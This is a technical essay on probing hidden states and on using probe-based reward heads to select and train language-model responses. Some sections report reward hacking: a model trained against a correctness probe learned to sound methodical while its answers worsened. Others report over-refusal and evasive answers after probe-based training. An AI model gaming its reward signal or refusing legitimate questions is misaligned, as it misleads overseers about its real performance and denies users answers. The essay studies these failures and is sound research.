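Information can be present in a text without being linearly decodable from a model's hidden states. For example, a string of 0s and 1s fully determines whether the number of 1s is odd. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track this. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, linear probes did poorly in the early layers and almost perfectly at the last one. Something similar happens in large models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, while a probe that learns which tokens to combine was right 87.98% of the time.

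**Decodable but not learned.** A probe can succeed on a network with random weights, as in the name-role experiment below.

Training can make a distinction readable before the model's output reflects it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. The model was given openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". A probe for whether the subject was plural scored 0.60 on the untrained network and 0.93 after 512 of 143,000 training steps. At step 512, the model's choice between the two verbs was right 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, it was always right.

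The second and third claims can be true even when the first is false. For example, the text of a question doesn't determine whether the researcher it names exists. If a head predicts this accurately, and neither the spelling nor the wording indicates the answer, the information must come from the model's weights.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might score well because it has memorised the right label for each word, not because the hidden state contains the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. Their control task works as follows:

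1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might always count as an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

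| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe is almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more selective, though it still memorises a lot.

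Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe, since a probe that could learn the task by itself should learn it from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this objection. The same linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second and 75.7% from an untrained network. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a word's identity can be read from the vectors.

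Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one extension. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

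A reward head needs a similar adaptation. If a coin toss decides the label of every pair, any head will score about 50% on held-out pairs, and subtracting 50 from the real accuracy adds no information. The random labels therefore have to follow a rule that also applies to the test pairs. For kalomaze's data, a tester could toss one coin per researcher to decide whether the confident answer or the disclaimer counts as chosen, then test on new questions about the same researchers. A score well above 50% would mean that the head can memorise labels by name. Testing the real head only on researchers absent from its training data would prevent such memorisation from raising its score.

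### Probes on untrained networks

Another control is to repeat the experiment on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. The second layer's accuracy is only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, but the probe's selectivity is 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. This suggests that the probe on the trained layer relies less on recognising individual words.

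He and colleagues report a case in which the untrained network does nearly as well as the trained one. They used prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", which should continue with "Jane". The probe predicts whether the recipient is the first or the second person named. Each prompt is paired with one that reverses the roles, so both contain the same words in a different order. On Pythia-6.9B with its initial random weights, a logistic probe of the final hidden state had an accuracy of 0.928.

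A probe can distinguish roles using a random network's activations because they retain information about the input. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into the last one, and the mixture probably depends on their order. The probe learns from labelled examples which mixtures go with which role.

This result undermines any attempt to infer what the model learned from the probe's accuracy. With a slightly different fitting method, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.92 at initialisation to 1.00 at the end of training, so training can explain at most 8 percentage points of that accuracy. Someone who probed only the finished model would have seen a perfect score and might have credited all of it to training. The model may still have learned about the roles, and much better evidence for this is that, by the end of training, the model itself preferred the right name practically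 every time.

The same check weakens a claim about number comparison. Probes for which of two numbers is larger reached 0.86 on the untrained network and 1.00 on the trained one. Individual numbers appeared in both the training and test prompts, so a probe could learn a value for each number even if the model never compared them. He and colleagues conclude that these scores don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

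An untrained baseline would be particularly useful for kalomaze's head, because a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B has not been trained on any researcher's name. If a head on that copy ranked pairs about unseen researchers well above chance, the cue would have to be in the text, such as the spelling of the names or details in the questions. If it scored about 50% and the head on the trained model scored 99%, training would explain the difference, though the head might still be detecting whether a researcher is famous rather than whether they exist.

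A different trained model can also serve as a baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict which prompts would make a 70-billion-parameter model give an unusual kind of response, with balanced accuracy peaking at 0.866. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses reached 0.72, because the prompts that triggered them in the larger model were more ambiguous and the small model also represented this ambiguity. Much of the 0.866 therefore reflects the prompts rather than anything particular to the larger model.

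### How much data a probe needs

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two properties even though one is much easier to read. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) treats this ease as the main thing a probe should measure. One simple way to measure it is to check the probe's accuracy when it is trained on fewer examples. In an earlier study that Hewitt and Liang discuss, untrained networks almost matched trained ones when the probe had plenty of training data, but fell clearly behind when it had little.

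Description length combines a head's accuracy and the amount of data it needs into one number. Belinkov credits Voita and Titov with introducing it to probing in 2020. It is the number of bits one person needs to send another the labels of, say, 1,000 pairs when both already have the hidden states. Before each label is sent, both train the same head on the labels sent so far. If the head assigns probability p to the next label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair divided by ln 2 (about 0.69).

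A head that guesses has a log loss of 1 bit per pair, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs. Suppose one head guesses for 50 pairs, then becomes 99% accurate and assigns 99% probability to each choice. Its loss on each later pair averages 0.081 bits, so its total is 50 + 950 × 0.081, or about 127 bits. A head that needs 800 pairs to reach the same accuracy has a total loss of about 816 bits. Both heads end equally accurate, but the property the first one reads is much easier to extract.

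The model may also be more likely to use properties that are easy to extract. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which lower description lengths were associated with predictions consistent with the property. But a shortcut such as text length can also have a very low description length, so users can't determine from this measure which property the head reads.

### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output. The simplest version deletes the probe's direction, with the same projection Fein and colleagues used to remove a length direction from reward models. If the model then does its task worse, researchers often conclude that it needed the information. If nothing changes, they often conclude that it didn't.

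Jiang shows that the deletion usually leaves the information in place, so neither conclusion follows. Suppose the hidden state stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the model also reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there. A model that reads the second copy depends on y too, but its performance doesn't change.

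Both outcomes occurred in Jiang's experiments. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe still scored 1.000. In a Mamba network tracking odd and even counts, a new probe scored 0.988 after the deletion, compared with 0.987 before it.

A better test is to repeatedly train probes and delete their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the probe directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to the original, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. One of these models had lost only 0.02% on one task when Jiang deleted a single direction. The test covers only linearly encoded information, so a model could still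 be using a nonlinear copy.

Deleting a direction can still show that the model is sensitive to it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a truth probe's direction from one layer of a model, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements and made no difference on the rest. Removing 16 sparse autoencoder features, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and affected the output, changed behaviour on 12.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features.

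### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of deleting one. The best direction for detecting a behaviour is often a poor one for causing it. For example, suppose the hidden state is (y + n, n), where y is 1 if the behaviour is present and −1 if it isn't, and n is unrelated variation. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because (y + n) − n = y. But adding a vector along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. If the rest of the network uses only the first number, a vector of length 1 along (1, −1) raises it by 0.71, while one of the same length along (1, 0), the direction of the difference between the two class averages, raises it by 1.

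Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions between these two kinds on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, a direction in between had a 27–56% larger effect than the difference of averages itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

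Restricting a probe to directions that affect the model's output can make it better at steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, often about as well as the difference of averages, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently gained a little accuracy from directions that the model hardly responds to.

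Galeone and colleagues ran the experiment closest to kalomaze's head. Their probes separated real from invented entities perfectly in a small Gemma 2 model, but adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A second detection direction, built from words that typically open cautious or confident answers, lowered fabrication from about 70% to 40%. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusing (cosine 0.12).

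Galeone and colleagues then rotated this second direction 15° towards refusal. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one false refusal among 55 real entities. They present the rotation as a way to partly connect detecting with acting, but on these questions they compared it only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one answer. Most of the gain may therefore have come from steering itself rather than from the rotation.

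Some behaviours don't show this gap. In the same model, one direction detected whether the output would wrap data in formatting marks, and adding that direction removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

A direction can also steer a model well when it comes from a token position where a probe detects almost nothing. In Luikham's study of Llama 3.1 70B, a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.530 at the last token of the prompt, yet directions from that token steered best. Subtracting the spontaneous-deception direction made 86% of fabricated responses honest, and subtracting the matching direction from instructed deception did so for 97%. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so a study without that control would have greatly overstated the effect.

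The measured effect of steering also depends on which behaviour is measured. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama 3.1 8B and asked it whether a conversation was high-stakes. They scaled the effect so that 1 equals the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. On new data, steering with the difference of averages moved the answer by 1.34, while steering with the logistic probe's direction moved it by 0.32, although the logistic probe was the better detector. The model's written responses hardly changed, with their rating rising from 1.67 out of 10 before steering to at most 2.38. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed, and a logistic probe that learned which tokens to read steered best.

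Even successful steering shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the model normally uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B a list that paired names with tasks and asked for one person's task. The model got 271 trials wrong. Steering it towards the answer that a probe decoded fixed 174 of these errors, compared with 21 for a random direction. These corrections alone do not show that the model knew the answer and failed to say it.

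Their counterexample shows why a correct probe can't establish this. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1, and the hidden state contains it exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer whenever the model is wrong, but so does a decoder that reads only the model's two scores. The information is therefore still in the scores, and is hidden only when the model chooses the higher one.

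### Does a small probe settle the matter?

Many researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can compute so little. They reason that if such a simple function succeeds, the model must already have done the difficult computation in producing the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang's table gives this some support, since the linear probe is much less accurate on random tags than the large nonlinear one.

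Critics of this argument point out that a linear probe can read a shortcut just as easily. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. Such a test compares two sets of questions, which may differ in many other ways. The paper therefore requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets.

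The two sides are mostly ruling out different explanations of a head's accuracy, one that the head computed the distinction itself and the other that it reads a shortcut. If the honest response is always also the shorter one in the data, a head that reads honesty and a head that reads brevity score the same on the real labels. Both also score about 50% on random labels, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the shortcut as well as with the intended property. The two heads therefore have the same selectivity, which is the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones. A head's low capacity is evidence that it didn't compute the distinction itself, but it doesn't show which distinction the head reads.

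Every sycophantic reply in Bajwa and Poesio's data agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the candid replies, because the user is sometimes right. A probe that read only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie it with the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. Their best sycophancy probe scored 0.879 on new arithmetic questions. If the mix of replies there is similar, that is only 0.024 higher than reading agreement alone would score. They acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut.

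A linear head with more weights than training pairs can still memorise those pairs, so it takes a sound held-out test to rule out memorisation. Once a reward head has passed such a test, the main remaining doubt is whether it relies on shortcuts, and the critics have the stronger case on that point.

### When a reward head needs the causal claim

Someone who uses a head to rank finished responses doesn't need the model to use the distinction. The score only has to track the intended property on those responses, however they were produced. Ordinary reward models often score text that a different model wrote, so the scoring model's use of the distinction couldn't have shaped that text. It also doesn't matter whether training created the distinction. A head on a random network would be just as useful if it ranked the responses equally well, and it would take less compute to build.

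Changing the model through the head's direction, or explaining the model's behaviour by that direction, requires the causal claim. "Adding this direction will make Qwen3-8B admit ignorance" is a causal claim, and so is "Qwen3-8B recognises that the researcher is invented and makes up a biography anyway". The second also needs evidence that the head reads recognition rather than something that coincides with it.

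Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on questions about facts of varying obscurity. This raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18–44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer changed between attempts, but by only 2–5 points when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering of this kind may therefore be least effective on the errors that look most confident.

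A typical reward head reads the last token of a finished response, and the hidden state there can't affect words the model has already written. A tester would therefore also have to add the head's direction at different tokens, from the end of the question onwards, while the model writes its answer. Random directions that disturb neutral text equally would be the control. If the model uses the distinction that kalomaze's pairs were meant to teach, it should disclaim more often for invented researchers but not for real ones. If disclaimers become more common for both, the direction is only making the model more reluctant to answer.

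## Using the head to select or train responses

The simplest way to use a head's ranking is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Training the model to write high-scoring responses on the first try has a more lasting effect. Both methods depend on how well the head ranks the highest-scoring responses, which a held-out test barely covers. Pairwise accuracy averages over typical pairs, but with N = 64, the response that best-of-N keeps comes on average from the top 1.5% by score. Such responses may be unlike any in the training pairs, and a head can rank the other 98.5% perfectly while misranking these.

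### How a rare error comes to win

Suppose we sample many responses from Qwen3-8B to a question about an invented researcher. Of these, 30% are honest admissions of not knowing the name, which the head scores 2. Another 69% are ordinary made-up biographies, which score 0. The remaining 1% are long apologies for not knowing the name, followed by a made-up biography. These score 5 because they contain far more disclaimers than an honest response does.

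The head scores an honest response above a randomly chosen bad one unless the bad one is a long apology. One in 70 bad responses is a long apology, so the head's pairwise accuracy is 98.6%. Synthetic pairs would probably contain no long apologies, in which case its accuracy on them would be 100%.

Best-of-N selects a long apology if the N samples include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. It selects an honest response if the samples include at least one honest response and no long apology, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

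| N | Honest admission | Ordinary biography | Apology, then biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 16 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

The best N here is 10, where 88% of the kept responses are honest. Above 10, more sampling gives higher scores but worse responses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. The held-out accuracy doesn't show where the turning point is, because that depends on how often the model writes the responses that the head gets wrong.

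### Selecting with a linear head

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, used a linear head on a frozen model for a softer kind of selection. Their method samples k responses, computes a score Q for each, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(Q/β). A small β nearly always picks the top score, while a large β hardly changes the model's behaviour. As k grows, the chance of ending up with response y approaches

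π(y) = p₀(y) e^(Q(y)/β) / (average of e^(Q/β) over the model's responses)

where p₀(y) is the chance that the model writes y. The reason is that, among very many samples, y turns up in proportion to p₀(y), and the selection step then multiplies its chance by e^(Q(y)/β).

This π is also the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from p₀, which measures how far π has moved from the original model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often maximises the same objective, so selection can approximate the distribution that training aims for without changing the model's weights.

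The KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from the original model, but it doesn't correct the head's errors. In the example above, β = 2 gives 50% honest responses and 7% long apologies, while β = 0.5 gives 7% honest responses and 93% long apologies. No β gives more than 55% honest responses, so on this question even the best β does worse than best-of-10.

Li, Jelassi and colleagues fitted a head on Code-LLaMA-7B to 464 programming problems. Using it to choose among 48 programs per problem raised the share of test problems solved from 29% to 46%. At least one of the 48 programs was correct on 76% of problems. This head was trained to compare programs written for the same problem. Heads trained to predict each program's success separately reached only 38–40%, and did slightly worse as the number of programs grew. They had partly learned which problems are hard, which doesn't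 help in choosing between programs for the same problem. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same advantage as the first head, because it also compares responses to the same prompt.

Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, built a head that scores mathematical solutions from the hidden states of the model that wrote them. It reads all layers at every token and computes two linear functions, a score for that token and a gate that sets how much the score counts. The final score is the average of the token scores weighted by their gates, so the head isn't strictly linear, but it has only about 300,000 parameters on Ministral-8B. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions with eight of the model's own solutions each, labelled right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of 500 test questions from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, that Ministral answered correctly with this head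 and with EurusRM-7B, a full reward model that reads the text.

| Scorer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state head | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| EurusRM-7B | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned on the task | 56.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.8 |

EurusRM-7B shows an extreme form of the failure in the toy example, since using it to choose among even four samples gives worse results than taking one. Fine-tuning it on the same datasets and on solutions written by the same models removed the decline, so the training data seem to matter more than whether the scorer reads text or hidden states. The hidden-state head was trained on the kind of solutions it later had to choose between, unlike kalomaze's head, whose disclaimers came from a model following a prefilled note.

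### Benchmark rank and the model's own errors

A benchmark made from other models' responses may be a poor guide to how well a head selects among a model's own responses. Li and colleagues, who trained their heads on damaged image captions, tested this with best-of-16 selection on 2,500 prompts. A head's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much selecting with it improved the responses.

The captions these heads selected were no better than the model's greedy caption, written by always taking the most probable next token. Yet the 16 samples usually included a much better caption. A perfect selector would have cut the share of captions that mention an absent object to 6–9%. On two sets of questions about images, choosing the most common answer among the 16 samples beat choosing with the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

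The heads helped on a harder set of questions, where the most common answer was wrong 32% of the time. On these questions, the 2-billion-parameter model's head beat majority vote by 10.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's head by 7.2, although the larger model's head had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. A judge that needed no training and used only the probability a model assigned to each response gained 9.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain depends mainly on whether the generator's majority answer can be trusted, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

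They then changed only the training pairs. They sampled responses from the model, labeled them right or wrong with automatic checks, and paired right and wrong responses to the same prompt. A head trained on 3,462 such pairs cut the share of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points compared with greedy captions, and by 4.1 points on a captioning task outside its training data. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench. Two heads trained on damaged captions scored higher, at 66.9% and 68.2%, but didn't help with captions.

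The gain is narrower than it may seem, because the same check labelled the captions and measured success. That check covers a fixed list of objects, so the head may have learned to favour captions that don't mention those objects without becoming more accurate about anything else. But a similar result appeared with generated pictures, where a head trained on checked examples beat random choice by 5.4 points, while one trained on damaged captions did 6.5 points worse.

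The same approach would suit the knowledge head. A tester could sample 64 answers per question, select the highest-scoring answer among the first N for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and read the selected answers. If their quality falls as N grows, the tester could use the wrong answers that were selected as the rejected responses in the next set of pairs.

### From selecting to training

Best-of-N can only find responses that the unchanged model already writes. If the long apologies in the toy example made up one response in a million, best-of-64 would almost never sample one. Reinforcement learning removes this protection. It samples responses, adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more probable, and repeats the process with the adjusted model, so a response that was once very rare can become common.

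kalomaze used the knowledge head as the reward for Qwen3-8B. In the first attempts, the prompts contained unequal numbers of real and invented researchers, and the reward was the raw score with no upper limit. On held-out questions, the model became more likely to deny knowledge of real people. In the version that worked, kalomaze balanced the two kinds of prompt and replaced the goal of the highest possible score with that of matching the spread of scores among chosen responses. Over about 300 steps, the model learned to question invented researchers without denying real ones, and its responses became slightly more varied. In one example on a different kind of question, it also corrected a user's false claim, though it got another detail wrong.

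Both changes have a plausible mechanism, but kalomaze made them together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Four runs, one for each combination, would separate their effects.

The head's average scores give a reason to balance prompts about real and invented researchers. A model that always disclaims scores 1.88 on invented researchers and 0.36 on real ones, while a model that always answers confidently scores 0.50 and 2.08. If more than about 55% of the prompts concern invented researchers, always disclaiming scores higher. A model that disclaims only for invented researchers would outscore both at any mix, but training may strengthen one of the two general habits first. kalomaze doesn't say which kind of prompt was more common.

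This kind of spillover does occur. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a model to judge whether programs were correct, using only buggy programs and rewarding it for finding bugs. Within 30 steps, the model went from calling 80% of correct programs correct to calling none of them correct. This result comes from a single run.

Using the raw score as the target always rewards a higher score. Chosen responses average about 2, so a response that scores 5 is outside the range that the head learned from, and its score means little. The new target, matching the spread of chosen scores, removes the incentive to leave that range, but it doesn't prevent bad responses that score 2.

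### A correctness probe as the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, shows that training on a very accurate probe can go badly. Qwen2.5-0.5B was asked to combine given numbers to reach a target number. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

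The researchers then made the probe's output the only reward. For about 30 steps, the probe's average output stayed close to the true accuracy. By step 100, the average had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run, which started from a less trained model, went wrong almost immediately, and the accuracy of its first answers fell from 29% to 7%.

The second model had learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock features such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. At least three of these features appeared in 15% of solutions from a model trained on whether its answers were correct, and in all of the second model's solutions, where they had almost no correlation with correctness. One problem required reaching 25 using 62, 58, 89 and 68 exactly once each. The second model's solution used each number once,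 but its expression, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), equals 84. In the probe's training data, solutions written in a methodical style were more often correct, so relying on style barely reduced the probe's accuracy until the model began to exploit it.

An upper limit on the reward isn't enough to prevent this, since the probe's output was a probability and could never exceed 1. Matching the spread of scores among correct solutions probably wouldn't have helped much either, because the model could have done that with wrong solutions in the right style, which already scored about as high as correct ones.

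Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's accuracy after this training. Steering along it gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. This is weak evidence for a new causal role, because the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors with 97 test cases, and most of it comes from the random direction lowering accuracy from the 23.7% measured without steering.

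They propose a safer use for the probe, as a baseline. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a reference value b from each reward, so that only better-than-expected responses become more probable. If b doesn't depend on the response in question, it has no effect on the average update:

Σ π(y) b ∇ln π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probe could therefore supply b, using its scores for the other responses to the same prompt, while an exact check of the arithmetic supplies the reward. Training would then not reward the model for fooling the probe. This argument is theoretical, because the researchers wrote the code for the comparison but did not run it. At most, the probe could make training less noisy.

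Two compromise runs used the probe together with an exact check. One multiplied the exact check's reward by the probe's output, which limits a wrong answer to a tenth of the maximum reward. In the other, the probe chose which four of eight solutions the model learned from. Neither run collapsed, and accuracy rose by 2.8 and 1.5 points, though these gains could be due to chance. But both designs need an exact check, and people mostly use reward heads when they don't have one.

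Even when training succeeds, it can be unclear how much the head contributed. Li and colleagues trained a captioning model on pairs of its own captions. When their head picked the pairs, the share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. With randomly picked pairs it fell to 41.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the head.

### Two ways to raise a score

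In the toy example, the score rises because the model writes different words. If the head reads the hidden states of the model in training, the score can also rise while the words stay the same. The average score is the sum of π(y)s(y) over all responses, and a small change in the model changes it by

Σ [change in π(y)] × s(y) + Σ π(y) × [change in s(y)]

The first sum comes from writing different responses and the second from giving the same responses different scores. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make this distinction with gradients. It separates three arrangements:

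- **The head reads a frozen copy of the model.** The score of a given text never changes, so only different words can raise it.
- **The head reads the model in training, but no gradient passes through the score.** Training doesn't aim to change the score of a given text, though that score may still drift as the weights change.
- **The gradient also passes through the score.** Training directly alters the hidden states so that the same text scores better.

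The last arrangement is the easiest to exploit. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used it to make models less harmful. When the probe was fixed, the hidden states moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step to track the changing hidden states reduced harmful answers, and the models retained at least 95% of their performance on general tests.

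The resulting behaviour was sometimes odd. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe scored only harmlessness, and this response is harmless, but few users would want it.

Fel and colleagues returned to the same problem and got a better result with a fixed probe. They took a direction from the difference between average hidden states, applied it to a frozen copy of the original model, and used the scores as rewards. At equal general performance, this gave less harmful behaviour than the continuously updated probes they tested. This doesn't contradict the first paper, which fixed the probe's weights but let the hidden states under them change. Fel and colleagues froze both the direction and the model that produced the hidden states.

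A frozen scorer wouldn't have prevented all of the failure in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment. Their scorer was a copy of the model, and they regularly replaced that copy with the latest version, so the scorer could have drifted somewhat. But the second model also clearly changed what it wrote.

Two other papers train models on scores from probes on a frozen language model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses linear probes to estimate the probability that a response meets each item on a list of criteria, and combines these probabilities into a reward. The probe used in training needed only 500 labelled responses, at a cost of about $2.43. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write useful practice tasks. It found that even an accurate, well-calibrated probe can be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to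 everything the model currently writes. Before training, the paper therefore measures how much the reward varies across the model's own samples.

That check matters for the knowledge head. kalomaze considers continuous scores useful when a model almost never shows the desired behaviour, because a yes-or-no reward would be zero for nearly every sample, while continuous scores still rank some failures above others and give training a place to start. But the head was trained on clear contrasts between disclaimers and confident answers, so its ability to rank made-up biographies against each other is largely untested.

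### A fixed head on a changing model

Training a language model can make a head less accurate even when the head plays no part in the reward. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe that reads which task a prompt has assigned to a given name, while the model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the training. A probe refitted to the trained model reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The remaining drop may mean that the model held less of the information or held it in a form that is harder to read, but the experiment doesn't show which.

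Other probes still work after the model changes substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions further trained on a reasoning model's output or for chat. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

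Geometry explains much of this. After a rotation of 30°, a fixed probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between the two groups. If the groups were four standard deviations apart and their spread stays the same, the AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. Tsatsos didn't test reinforcement learning, because the available models barely differed from their base versions.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested probes on logic problems where the reward led some models to claim that a statement followed from given rules when it didn't. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, a probe fitted before training still separated the statements that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But the scores had shifted, so at its original threshold the probe classified 55–98% of the statements that didn't follow as following.

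A shift like this doesn't affect best-of-N, but it could cause serious problems for kalomaze's method, which targets a particular range of scores. If the head reads the model being trained and training raises every score by 2, the old target no longer corresponds to good responses. Reading a frozen copy avoids the problem but requires running a second model.

The other remedy is to refit the probe, which takes little work if the old labelled texts are good enough. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits its probes by running the same labelled examples through the changed model. This corrects for shifts in the hidden states but not for changes in what the model writes. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe refitted on the old solutions would still have associated a methodical style with correctness. Correcting this would require labelling the wrong but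 methodical solutions that the model had learned to produce.
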